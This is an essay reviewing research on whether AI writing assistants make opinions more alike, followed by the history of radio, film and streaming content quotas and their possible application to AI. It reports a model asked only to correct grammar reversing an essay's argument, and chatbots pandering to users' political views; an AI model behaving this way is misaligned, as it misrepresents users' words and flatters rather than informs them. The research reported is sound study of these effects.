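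The human baseline is probably too high, since the newspaper's editors had invited the contributors, perhaps because they disagreed with each other. If the public had only five common arguments on a question, randomly chosen readers would score 41%, while a group with one supporter of each argument would score 100%. The models' 3.4% may also be too low, because Kim and colleagues reduced each model's repeated attempts to one representative argument. A model that made the usual argument in 60% of its attempts could therefore appear to make it every time.

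Two further results suggest that the editors' choices don't explain the whole gap. In 16 debates, at least three humans made the same main argument, so the editors had not obtained a different one from every contributor. In those debates, 41.0% of the humans' supporting reasons were still unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. Kim and colleagues also gave the models a sketch of each contributor's background, tone and main argument. When one model wrote on behalf of different contributors, only 18.4% of its supporting reasons were unique. This part of the study includes just 62 human essays, and people with different careers may still have more varied reasons than the general public. Researchers could easily get a fairer baseline by asking a random sample of adults the same questions.

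### Assistants with a planted opinion

A writing assistant can influence its user's opinion. Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant that favoured one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that these people were twice as likely as unassisted writers to take that side in their paragraph, and were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

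Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. Across two experiments, 2,582 participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons. Some had an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased towards one side. When a participant typed "In my view", for example, the tool suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

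According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who wrote with an AI auto-complete tool ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people without it. This was true even of those who accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of the people with the tool considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Reading the same suggestions as ordinary text had a weaker effect, so some of the influence seems to come from writing with the tool.

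Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its effect. A warning did help in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), in which 3,208 Americans talked with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds about a political topic. Telling people that chatbots can be prompted to persuade, and may present information selectively, cut the change in their opinions by about half. It may be easier to resist an opponent's argument than a suggestion that finishes your own sentence. But the two studies also used different topics and warnings, which may explain the different results instead.

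Testing a planted bias measures how susceptible people are, but not how ordinary assistants affect their opinions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues chose their tool's bias and kept it consistent. An ordinary assistant may have only a weak bias, or may lean whichever way its user does. Different assistants could also make people's opinions diverge, if half the population used one that favoured the death penalty and half used one that opposed it.

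The planted-bias experiments are most relevant to companies or governments that might bias an assistant, intentionally or not. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examined the "Explain this post" feature on the social network X, which uses the AI model Grok to add context to posts. The researchers gave Grok 78 posts about abortion, half pro-life and half pro-choice. Grok's comments supported the post's side about 24 percentage points more often for pro-life posts than for pro-choice ones. The bias was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed X's instruction to challenge mainstream narratives.

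### Assistants as people normally use them

For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 45 wrote alone and 55 could use an unbiased assistant, GPT-4o-mini, however they liked. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users of the model than among people without it. For instance, if 30% of the unassisted essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavily assisted ones would have been.

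The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants decided how much to use it. Of the 55 with access, 28 generated little or no text with it, and their essays resembled the unassisted ones. People without a strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write for them, in which case they would have been neutral anyway. The study also classified the essays' positions, not the writers' own views. Heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote alone were with theirs.

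A model can also change an opinion that someone has written down. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote before ChatGPT's release. One student had written that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. All three models shifted the essays in the same direction, which the researchers describe as support for self-driving cars.

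In a larger study, assistance made people seem more opinionated, not more neutral. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote a paragraph on each of three political proposals, then edited AI-written paragraphs until the text reflected their own views. On scales of 0 to 100, readers who did not know about the AI rated the writers of the assisted paragraphs as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident.

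The two findings are compatible because Röttger and colleagues gave their models the writer's rating, reasons or paragraph, so the models had a side to argue. When models in Kim and colleagues' debates received only the question, they took a strong position in 63.4% of essays, compared with 76.1% for humans. Assistants may therefore make people sound more extreme if they already have a firm opinion, and more neutral if they don't.

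Political writing could then become more alike in other ways even if writers still disagreed. Readers' impressions of the assisted paragraphs varied less on 22 of the 29 characteristics that Röttger and colleagues measured. The standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5, partly because AI made the least confident writers seem much more confident but barely changed how confident the most confident ones seemed. Writers edited the AI's text only 23% of the time, and in a follow-up study, disclaimers about such distortions did not lead writers to edit more.

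These findings are about text, but Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested more directly whether ordinary chatbots make people's own views converge. They recruited 4,088 Americans. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the rest talked with a model about travel. About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On US political questions, their ratings moved up or down by an average of 0.94 points on a scale of 0 to 10, although answers also vary somewhat when people simply retake a survey.

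The six models influenced people's views in much the same way, but those views did not become more alike. Their standard deviation rose by about 0.1, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not detectably change. The rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so the chatbots may not have pushed views apart either. But these results are evidence against a large, immediate convergence from a single conversation.

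In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 adults gave advice on other people's dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision, while others read a fixed AI-written text. The chatbot users then gave more weight to personal values such as achievement, relative to social ones, than the readers did. This effect had mostly disappeared by the next dilemma. Rahman and colleagues found no convergence in values or advice, but with about 50 people for each chatbot, they could easily have missed modest convergence.

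### A model of how opinions spread

Small effects on individuals could add up if people influence one another. To study this, Tsirtsis and colleagues first had nine language models write or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. The models were told to preserve the author's meaning, but they still nudged posts towards certain positions, such as support for gun control and opposition to atheism. The researchers then built a mathematical model in which an AI edits what people post before others read it.

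In the mathematical model, an opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In each round,

a person's new opinion = λ × their original opinion + (1 − λ) × the average opinion they read.

The number λ measures stubbornness. In the simplest version, AI changes an opinion x before anyone reads it, so that

opinion as read = m × x + (1 − m) × ν.

Here m is the weight the author's own opinion keeps, and ν is the opinion the AI pulls everyone towards. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and whose own opinion never changes.

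Suppose λ is 0.3, m and ν are both 0.8, and the average original opinion is 0.4. The AI's edits raise the average opinion that people read to 0.48. After the first round, the average opinion is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.48 = 0.456. The AI then edits posts that are already more favourable, so the average reaches 0.487 after the second round and eventually settles at 0.527. The total rise of 0.127 is about 1.6 times the 0.08 from a single round of editing, and the average has moved from against to slightly in favour. If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the general rule is

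total shift ÷ shift from one round of editing = (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated AI editing on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, basing the edits on those of Google's Gemma 3. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias introduced by one round of editing.

These results describe the average opinion, but whether people also become more alike depends on whom they listen to. The table shows the same formulas applied to two camps of equal size, whose original opinions average 0.2 and 0.6, with λ, m and ν unchanged.

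| | First camp | Second camp | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each camp reads only its own posts, no AI | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Each camp reads only its own posts, with AI | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Everyone reads everyone, no AI | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Everyone reads everyone, with AI | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.12 |

A shared AI brings the camps closer if they are isolated, because it is the only influence they have in common. If they already read each other's posts, the AI moves both by the same amount and the gap doesn't change. On this account, a shared assistant is most likely to reduce differences between communities that otherwise have little contact, such as speakers of different languages.

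The mathematical model assumes that users accept every edit, that readers never suspect one, and that the AI pulls everyone towards the same opinion. But real chatbots often adapt to the user. In *AI Pandering*, researchers had language models pose as users with different politics and discuss immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with chatbots. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. If they do the same with real people, ν would differ from user to user, and the AI could preserve differences of opinion.

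Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions with language models playing the people. The AI's influence depended on how much it agreed with its users, what it knew about them and how similar the group's members were. Grisold and Schneider present these results as hypotheses, which is appropriate because when language models played the participants in Dong and Yakura's study, they were far less varied than the real people.

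### Evidence from real populations

No panel study, which would question the same people repeatedly, has shown a population's views converging as its members began using AI assistants. The closest evidence is a conference abstract by Sarma and Rajan, *Algorithmic Persuasion in Human–LLM Interactions*. They analysed about 1.8 million exchanges between some 400,000 users and 35 models, estimating users' opinions from their messages. They report that individuals' opinions became more diverse while opinions overall gathered into fewer clusters, which they call the "entropy paradox".

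This is weak evidence of convergence. People write to chatbots mostly to get something done, so their messages may change only because they have moved on to another part of the task. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) studied 4.3 million conversations, many of them from the same sources, and found political content in 3.9%. Even in these, users mostly wanted information or help with a text, and few stated an opinion. Zu warns against treating such records as ready-made data on attitudes.

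Surveys suggest that few people rely on chatbots for politics so far. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) polled 1,892 American voters in May 2026 and found that 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots, while 68% expected to use news articles to learn about candidates. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that lasting change in public opinion will remain difficult even if AI use becomes widespread, because most people will still follow little political news. But people could pick up an assistant's views while asking about something else, such as a school essay or a job application.

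Comparing the opinions of people who use AI with those of people who don't would be a misleading way to test whether AI narrows opinion. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) documents a persistent partisan gap in how much Americans say they use AI at work. If one party's supporters are overrepresented among users, users will have more similar views even if AI hasn't changed anyone's mind.

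### Convergence and depolarization

A narrowing of opinion doesn't necessarily reduce polarization, though some people would welcome it if it made political camps less hostile to each other. Polarization usually refers to the distance between camps, or to how much they dislike each other, while convergence also includes a loss of differences inside a camp. If all the members of each party adopted their party's average view, opinions would be less diverse, but the parties would be as far apart as before.

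The Financial Times columnist Burn-Murdoch argues in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* that chatbots reduce polarization. He used survey responses to test how the most popular chatbots would influence conversations about politics, and found that they nudged people away from extreme positions and towards those of experts. He adds that Grok, on average, steered conversations towards the centre-right. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" by the standards of social science. Hewitt and colleagues' experiment with real users also gives reason to doubt his claim, because it found no narrowing of the partisan gap.

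Chatbots designed to reduce polarization can do so. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested a bot that tried to move Americans towards moderate views on support for Ukraine. It reduced polarization by about 20 percentage points, and Walter reports that the effects persisted after a month. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI*, had bots argue against people's most polarized views, and those views became less extreme.

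A bot that moves everyone towards the midpoint makes their views more alike by design. Whether that is a loss depends partly on why people come to agree. In the deliberative polls that Hewitt and colleagues used for comparison, citizens read balanced material, questioned competing experts and discussed the issues in small groups. The gap between Democrats and Republicans then shrank by 0.31 points on the 10-point scale. The citizens moved closer after hearing more arguments, as people might with the Zurich chatroom bot that raises neglected points. If people instead agree because they all received the same argument, they have fewer ways to notice if it is wrong. Someone who measured only polarization would count both cases as improvements.

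### What a panel study would need to measure

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment with 600 to 900 adults. A third would have no access to the study's chatbot, a third would use it freely, and a third would use a version that presents several perspectives. The researchers would survey everyone's political attitudes at the start, after three months and after six.

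To test for convergence, such a study would also need to compare the spread of views in each group and ask people to explain their views in their own words, without an assistant. Researchers could then use Kim and colleagues' measure to check whether people's reasons had become more alike. If the average view shifted but views and reasons stayed as varied, the assistant would have influenced people without making them more alike. A survey with only multiple-choice questions would not detect a narrowing of reasons if people's positions stayed as varied.

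The study would also have to be larger, because a change in the spread of opinions is hard to detect. With 300 people in each group and roughly bell-shaped opinions, the groups' standard deviations would have to differ by about 11% for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 3,000 in each, a difference of under 4% would be enough. To see whether effects multiply as people influence one another, researchers would need to assign assistants to whole towns or workplaces. Otherwise, people in the control group who talk with users every day may pick up the same opinions.

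## Did broadcast quotas and cultural subsidies increase diversity?

Governments have used quotas to protect local culture since the 1920s, so there is a much longer record of their effects than of the effects of AI assistants. Quotas have usually put more domestic work on air or on screen, and they may have raised sales of French and Canadian music. There is much less evidence that they made domestic work more varied. French radio stations met their quota partly by repeating a few hits. There is even less evidence about the effects of subsidies.

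A policy can change the domestic share of what stations or cinemas offer, the domestic share of what people hear or watch, the variety of domestic works, and the industry's chances of survival. It can succeed on one of these without succeeding on the others. Suppose a quota raises a station's domestic plays from 200 a week to 400, but the number of different domestic songs it plays falls from 50 to 40. The domestic share of its output has doubled, but variety has fallen. If the extra plays come at three in the morning, few people hear them. The CRTC's *On Quotas as they are Found in Broadcasting Music* (2012), a report by Canada's broadcasting regulator, lists promoting diversity, building record sales and developing national identity among the aims of such rules, as if they went together.

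### Britain's quota quickies

In the 1920s, a British cinema that wanted the latest American hit also had to book several other American films. These were cheap because they had already recovered their costs at home. The Cinematograph Films Act of 1927 was intended to make room for British films. It required distributors to acquire, and cinemas to show, a growing proportion of them (evidence to the Departmental Committee on Cinematograph Films, 1936).

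The quotas began at 7.5% for distributors and 5% for cinemas. They rose to 20% by 1936 according to The Silver Scream's *What are Quota Quickies*, or by 1938 according to *Cinematograph Films Act 1927*, a page on a film fan site. A film counted as British if it had a British producer, its studio scenes were shot in a British studio, and 75% of its wages went to people from Britain or the Empire.

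These conditions did not include a minimum budget. A distributor with 37 American films to sell needed three British ones to reach 7.5%. If its profits came from the American films, it had an incentive to buy the cheapest British films that qualified. People called these films "quota quickies". Because the distributors' quota was higher than the cinemas', some of them could count toward it even if few cinemas showed them.

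The Act still seems to have helped the industry. British films reached 25% of those shown, according to the fan site, and many were popular. Sedgwick (1995), in *The British Film Industry and the Market for Feature Films in Britain*, argues that production grew from a very low base to challenge Hollywood's share of the British market within a decade. He thinks historians have overlooked this because they associate the period with cheap, poor films. The quota may not explain all of the growth, because sound also arrived in the late 1920s and may have given audiences a new reason to watch British actors. These figures also don't measure how varied the films were.

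In 1938, Parliament set new quotas of 15% for distributors and 12.5% for cinemas. Terra Media's *cinema and film laws* explains that the 1938 Act aimed to encourage films with bigger budgets that could compete abroad, though producers feared it would bring more American production to Britain. An Act in 1948 abolished the distributors' quota but kept the one for cinemas.

### French songs on French radio

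France first asked radio stations to promise in their licences to play French music, but many broke the promise. A law of 1 February 1994 therefore required that, from 1996, at least 40% of the songs on private stations be in French or a regional language, and that half of those come from new talent or new productions. Songs in English do not count towards this quota, even if the singer is French. Later changes let stations for older listeners choose a 60% quota with less new music, and let stations that promote young talent choose a 35% quota with more.

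In *Comparative analysis of music content legislation on radio and digital platforms*, Llorens Maluquer (2024) reports that French-language songs rose from under 20% of radio output in 1994 to almost 33% in 2018. The French record industry also points out that French artists made 80% of the 200 best-selling albums in 2018. But there is no equivalent figure from before the quota, and this one counts artists by nationality instead of language.

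Kyle and Niu (2017), in *Strategic responses to cultural quotas*, examined 11.5 million songs that 34 large stations played between January 2013 and April 2016. Stations played about 1.5 more minutes of French-language music per quarter of an hour during the daytime and evening hours when the quota applied than at other times, compared with an average of 3.1 minutes over all hours. On Fun Radio, a station with a young audience, French music almost disappeared when the quota hours ended. The quota clearly affected what stations played, although most fell short of their targets and the regulator punished violations only mildly. The 1.5 minutes may overstate how much French music the quota added, because stations could have moved French songs from the night to the day.

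When their audience was about 2.7 times as large, stations also played roughly 10% less music in French but only 3% less in English. To rule out the possibility that listeners switching off French songs caused this pattern, Kyle and Niu used only the changes in audience that follow from the time of day and the date, such as those during the morning commute. Commuters may have different tastes from other listeners, which could explain part of the difference between French and English.

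A simple example shows how a station can meet its quota this way. Suppose it has 100,000 listeners in a quiet hour and 300,000 in a busy one. If French songs fill 60% of its music time in the quiet hour and 20% in the busy hour, it meets a 40% quota. But they make up only 30% of the music its audience hears:

(0.6 × 100,000 + 0.2 × 300,000) ÷ 400,000 = 0.3.

### The rule against repetition

Stations could also fill the quota by playing the same French songs more often. Perona (2010), in *How Broadcasting Quotas Harm Program Diversity*, cites research by Ranaivoson in which the average song went from 3.3 plays a week in 1997 to 6.6 in 2005. French music's share of airtime less than doubled over that period, so Perona concludes that the number of French songs played must have fallen. But both years come after the quota began, and the averages appear to cover songs in every language.

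Repetition was also common on French radio in general. Perona reports that 2.4% of all titles accounted for about 75% of plays in 2008. Llorens Maluquer cites a study for the culture ministry in which 2% to 3% of French-language songs made up 75% of the plays that counted towards the quota. These figures are similar, so the quota may simply have brought French songs into a format that already relied on a few hits. The result still disappointed the quota's supporters. In *Question écrite n° 55287*, the deputy Féron complained that only 50 titles had made up half of all plays of new French-language songs in 2013.

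An amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed a remedy, and a version of it became law in July 2016. If a station's ten most-played French-language songs make up more than half of its French-language plays in a month, the plays above that half don't count towards the quota. Suppose a station plays 10,000 songs in a month, 4,000 of them in French, and its top ten account for 2,600 of those 4,000. Only 2,000 of the top ten's plays count, so the station's counted share of French-language songs falls from 40% to 34%. To comply, it could replace 600 plays of the top ten with other French-language songs.

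The same reform let stations lower their quota by five percentage points if they promised more new releases, less repetition, and a wider range of songs, artists and record labels. In effect, the government accepted a smaller French share in return for more variety. The regulator also made it harder for stations to meet the quota by playing short excerpts. According to Vie publique, the French government's information site, a song now generally has to play for two minutes to count, up from one.

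The cap on repetition seems to have had some effect. According to a government reply to a deputy, published by the Assemblée nationale, the number of French-language titles among the 100 most played rose strongly on a panel of 42 stations. But Llorens Maluquer reports that French songs lost ground in the top ten, and that some stations changed their style or played less music to avoid the problem. Provendier and Victory reviewed the reform for parliament in *Mission « flash » sur les quotas de chansons francophones applicables aux radios privées* (2019). According to Llorens Maluquer, they credited the quotas with giving French music more exposure.

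France's radio quota for domestic music did not stop stations from relying on a few songs, and the government had to add a separate rule for variety. Even that rule is lenient, because a station can still give half of its French-music airtime to ten songs.

### How a quota can reduce variety

Perona argues that a quota can narrow the range of music even if every station obeys it honestly. In his model, each listener likes one genre and wants to hear a mix of domestic and foreign songs in it. Listeners who don't hear enough of their genre switch off. If keeping a genre's fans takes D domestic plays and F foreign plays, a station with time for T plays can serve

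number of genres = T ÷ (D + F).

Without a quota, the station chooses the mix of songs that keeps each genre's fans listening with the fewest plays. If a quota forces a different mix, the station needs more airtime to keep each genre's fans, so it drops the least popular genres.

Suppose the fans' enjoyment is √D + 2√F, so they get more from foreign songs, and they stay only if it reaches about 7.07. Two domestic plays and eight foreign ones reach that level with the fewest plays. If half of all plays must be domestic, the station needs about 5.6 of each. The table shows the effect on a station with time for 200 plays a day.

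| | No quota | 50% quota |
|---|---|---|
| Plays needed per genre | 10 | 11.1 |
| Genres served | 20 | 18 |
| Domestic plays a day | 40 | 100 |
| Different domestic songs | 20 | 18 |

Domestic airtime more than doubles, but the number of domestic songs falls. The last row depends on Perona's assumption that each genre has exactly one domestic song. In real life, more airtime could encourage record companies to produce more songs, which is the usual argument for a quota.

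Richardson and Wilkie (2013), in *Faddists, enthusiasts and Canadian divas*, include this response in their model. In the model, a mild quota makes success more profitable for domestic bands, so record companies sign more new ones. But the extra bands go into the genres where foreign music is most popular, because the quota creates room there. Richardson and Wilkie mention Celine Dion and Shania Twain as Canadian singers who might become "essentially indistinguishable from American singers". A quota could therefore give a country more musicians while making its music sound more like other countries' music.

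In the same model, adding a requirement to play new bands makes people listen less and gives record companies no further reason to sign them. France has such a requirement, but Kyle and Niu found that it made little difference because stations already played more new music than was required.

### How Canada scores a song

Canada's rules allow the outcome that Richardson and Wilkie describe, because they ignore what a song sounds like. Canada has had a radio quota since 1971, and at least 35% of the popular music on air must now be Canadian. Llorens Maluquer sets out the test, under which a song counts if it meets at least two of five conditions:

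- a Canadian is the main performer of the music or lyrics
- a Canadian composed all the music
- a Canadian wrote all the lyrics
- the song is a live performance that took place entirely in Canada and was either recorded or broadcast live there
- a Canadian wrote it with a foreigner and has at least half of the credit for both music and lyrics, in a performance or recording later than 1 September 1991

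A song with words and music by a Montréal songwriter counts as Canadian even if an American singer records it in Los Angeles, because it meets two conditions. An American's song recorded there by a Toronto singer meets only one, so it doesn't count. Under a separate language quota, 65% of the vocal music that French-language stations play each week must be in French.

Under this test, officials don't have to judge whether a song expresses Canadian identity. The test is well suited to supporting Canadian musicians and songwriters, but it gives them no reason to sound different from Americans. In 2022 the regulator loosened the criteria and added a quota of at least 5% for emerging Canadian artists. That may bring more new artists onto the radio, but not necessarily more kinds of music.

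### Half a century of pop charts

The longest record of the effect on what people buy comes from *Pop Internationalism* (Ferreira and Waldfogel, 2010), which uses pop charts from 22 countries for 1960 to 2007, although some countries' charts began much later. Since the charts gave only rankings, the paper estimates sales by assuming that the second song sold half as much as the first, the fifth a fifth as much, and so on. On this estimate, domestic artists' share of worldwide consumption fell to less than half in the 1980s and then rose to almost 70% by 2007.

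American music did not take over either. Between 2003 and 2007, the United States' share of music sold across borders was about 1.2 times its share of the combined GDP of the 22 countries studied. Sweden's share of those sales was 3.2 times its share of GDP.

Quotas can't explain most of the rise in domestic music, because Ferreira and Waldfogel counted only four countries that had them: Australia, Canada, France and New Zealand. The domestic share also rose in the United States, Sweden and Brazil. To estimate what the quotas added, they fitted an equation of the form

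log(domestic share) = country level + year level + 1.49 × quota + effects of music television and the internet.

A 40% quota adds about 0.6 (1.49 × 0.4) to the logarithm of the domestic share, which multiplies the share by about 1.8. If domestic artists had 30% of the market, their share would rise to about 54%. The estimate passed two checks. Radio quotas had no detectable effect on the domestic share of cinema tickets, which they should not influence, and the estimate did not seem to reflect a trend that had begun five years earlier.

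There are still good reasons to doubt such a large effect. Some charts count radio plays as well as sales, so a quota can push songs up the charts even if nobody buys more of them. With only four quota countries, each one strongly affects the estimate, and Kyle and Niu describe New Zealand as having no content quotas.

After a country introduced a quota, its music's share of foreign markets rose by nearly half on average. Ferreira and Waldfogel take this as a sign that protected French music could succeed in Belgium on its merits. But if French music was becoming more popular for some other reason, its share would also have grown in both France and Belgium. The rise at home beyond that seen abroad was about as large as the rise abroad, but so uncertain that it could have been chance (0.36, with a standard error of 0.29). In their 2010 abstract, Ferreira and Waldfogel suggested that quotas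 may explain part of the growth in local music, but they left this out of the abstract they published in 2013.

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, compared the charts with online listening. In France and Canada, domestic music did considerably worse online than in the charts, as one would expect if radio quotas had raised its chart share. There was no such gap in Australia and New Zealand, where Nesta judged that the quotas had never been very effective. Early online listeners may also have had different tastes, so this comparison is only suggestive. More recently, Szczepanski (2025) reported in *The Centre National de la Musique unveils its annual study on musical* that French-language music was growing stronger on streaming platforms, which have not had to follow the radio quotas.

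All these studies measure who made the music, not how it sounds. As Ferreira and Waldfogel point out, French artists may be playing rock and roll, and Swedish artists may be singing in English. So domestic artists' share can rise even as countries' music becomes more alike.

### Korea's smaller quota

South Korea offers a test of what happens when a government weakens a quota. Its screen quota required cinemas to show Korean films on at least 146 days a year. Kyle and Niu note that the government halved this requirement in 2006 under pressure from the United States during trade negotiations between the two countries. Korean film did not collapse, and in 2020 Bong Joon-ho's *Parasite* became the first film not in English to win the Academy Award for best picture.

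The Korean industry's success after the government cut the quota doesn't show whether the industry had never needed it or had grown strong enough under decades of protection to do without it. A quota affects cinemas only if they would otherwise show fewer local films. If Korean films were already on screen for, say, 180 days a year, cutting the minimum from 146 to 73 would change nothing at first. Public support for film, private investment and the size of the Korean audience may all have mattered too. One celebrated film also isn't good evidence of variety. The case refutes only the claim that any cut to a quota must be fatal, since the industry thrived after this one.

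### Netflix and the European 30% rule

A radio station has a fixed number of hours, but a streaming service can add a French film without removing an American one. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2017), in *Netflix*, tested whether the service had made films from smaller countries more widely available. They gave each film a weight according to its share of its home country's film value, which they estimated from the number of people who had rated it online. Then they calculated

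reach = sum over a country's films of (film's weight × share of the population with access to it).

Suppose a country has three films. The first has half the weight and is available to everyone, the second has a quarter and is available to half the population, and the third has a quarter and is available to nobody. The country's reach is 50% + 12.5% + 0%, or 62.5%. The table gives approximate results across 56 countries for films from 2008 to 2014.

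| Origin of films | Reach in cinemas | Reach on Netflix, February 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 45% | 17.5% |
| United Kingdom | 35% | 12% |
| Australia | 30% | 16% |
| Sweden | 15% | 11% |

Almost every country's films had a smaller reach on Netflix than in cinemas, because Netflix buys only a limited selection. But America's lead in reach over Sweden fell from three to one in cinemas to about 1.6 to one on Netflix, while its lead over Britain grew slightly. Netflix therefore did not simply replace local films with American ones, though Aguiar and Waldfogel had no data on what people watched.

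In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a rule that at least 30% of Netflix's catalogue be European. In 2018 the EU adopted the 30% share for all video-on-demand services and required them to give European works prominence. Netflix was fairly close to that share. Aguiar and Waldfogel found that 13 European countries supplied about 24% of the films it carried anywhere in the world, although national catalogues differed.

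A service with 2,000 titles, 480 of them European, can reach 30% by adding 172 European titles or by deleting 400 titles from elsewhere. Deleting titles would leave viewers with less choice and no more European films than before. A service that adds titles could still buy cheap old films that hardly anyone watches, much as British distributors once bought quickies. The duty of prominence makes that less attractive, because the service has to put European works where people will see them. To judge whether the rule works, researchers need viewing figures as well as lists of titles.

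### Public money

A subsidy lets a government choose which work to fund, while a quota usually leaves the choice to stations, cinemas and distributors. But the committee that awards subsidies may also have narrow tastes.

French public radio provides a rough comparison between the two methods. French songs reached fewer people on private stations than they would have if the stations had spread them evenly over the quota hours, and more on public stations, which depend less on advertising. Public money may have removed the reason to avoid French songs when the most people are listening. But public stations also have a higher quota (50%) and may attract listeners who like French music more. The comparison also covers only the audience for French songs, not their variety.

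In theory, public funding doesn't always increase diversity more than quotas do. Richardson modelled two competing radio stations and found that a quota, a limit on advertising and a publicly funded station without advertising each made their programmes more alike. Kyle and Niu summarize a related paper by Richardson in which a quota increased the diversity of local content more effectively than either of the other two policies.

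Evidence from film quotas is mixed as well. Kyle and Niu cite Masood, who found that Brazil's cinema quota made foreign films there less varied, and Ren, who studied films from 78 countries and concluded that quotas and limits on investment increased the diversity of local films. Both could be right, because a cinema that has to make room for local films may drop an Iranian drama before a Hollywood blockbuster. Audiences could then see a wider range of local films and a narrower range of foreign ones.

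Governments can also use levies, which make companies in the industry pay for new local work. Canadian broadcasters must help fund the development of Canadian content, but they are also subject to the quota, so we can't tell from the growth of Canadian music how much each policy contributed.

International records also don't show whether these policies increased diversity. UNESCO's 2026 report on cultural policy draws on 133 national reports and 3,908 policies and measures from 2021 to 2024. It puts average government funding for culture below 0.6% of GDP and warns of "data deserts" in many areas. A list of policies shows what governments tried, but a country with 50 film programmes may have less varied films than a country with five.

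### Separating quotas from everything else

Countries that adopt quotas tend to differ from others in ways that also affect their culture. France has a large home market, generous arts funding and a language that sets its songs apart from American ones, so comparing it with Denmark would mix the effects of these differences with the effect of the quota. Comparing France before and after its quota began in 1996 is also unreliable, because domestic music had been becoming more popular around the world since the mid-1980s. Governments may also introduce quotas when local work is doing unusually badly and might have recovered anyway.

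Comparisons within a country would be more convincing. In March 2016 the French quota fell from 40% to 35% for some stations but not for others. Researchers could follow both groups and count how many different French songs they played and how many people heard those songs. They could study the cap on repetition in the same way, since it affected only stations whose ten most-played French songs filled more than half of their French airtime. The cap took effect only months after the quota fell, so they would need to separate the effects of the two changes.

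The EU's 30% rule may be easier to study because member states put it into national law at different times. *Film Availability in Netflix Country Stores in the EU* (Batikas, Gomez-Herrera and Martens, 2015) examined Netflix's catalogues before the rule existed, which gives researchers a baseline.

France already collects some of the data needed to judge whether quotas increase diversity. The Centre national de la musique's *Indicateurs de la diversité musicale en radio* (2023) has separate measures for the diversity of songs and artists, the exposure of French-language works, the spread of genres and the arrival of new music. These measures would detect a station that met its quota by repeating a few songs. To find out whether French songs were becoming more like American ones, researchers would also have to compare the music and lyrics.

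Researchers could run an actual experiment on subsidies. Film funds usually receive more good proposals than they can afford, so a fund could choose by lottery among those its judges rated about equally. That would show whether the money helps a film get made, but not whether it makes a country's films more varied. To test variety, a fund could fund the proposals with the highest average scores one year, then reserve some money the next year for proposals on which the judges strongly disagree, and keep alternating. After several rounds, researchers could compare the two groups of films for variety and audience size.

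## Which cultural policy tools could work on AI assistants?

Content quotas would transfer badly to AI assistants because they count finished works by origin, while an assistant mostly helps people write their own texts. A duty to make local works easy to find could work when people ask an assistant to recommend a film, song or book. Levies, subsidies, public datasets and independent monitoring are easier to adapt, though none of them alone makes people's writing more varied. Governments have started to adapt some of these tools to AI, mostly to protect local works and their creators.

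### A broadcaster and an assistant

A radio station has 24 hours a day to fill, so each domestic song added to meet a quota replaces a foreign one. An assistant can write another story set in Québec without withholding one set in Texas, and its users decide how many stories it writes. Suppose people in Québec request 20,000 stories a day and a law requires 30% of them, or 6,000, to be Québécois. If users already ask for that many Québécois stories, the quota changes nothing. If they don't, and the company chooses at random which other requests to fill with Québécois stories, someone who wanted a bedtime story about Tokyo could get one about Québec.

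The station also chooses among existing songs, whereas an assistant writes new text on request, and the user may then delete half of it. A quota would have to apply either to the assistant's draft, which the user may not keep, or to the finished text, which the company may never see.

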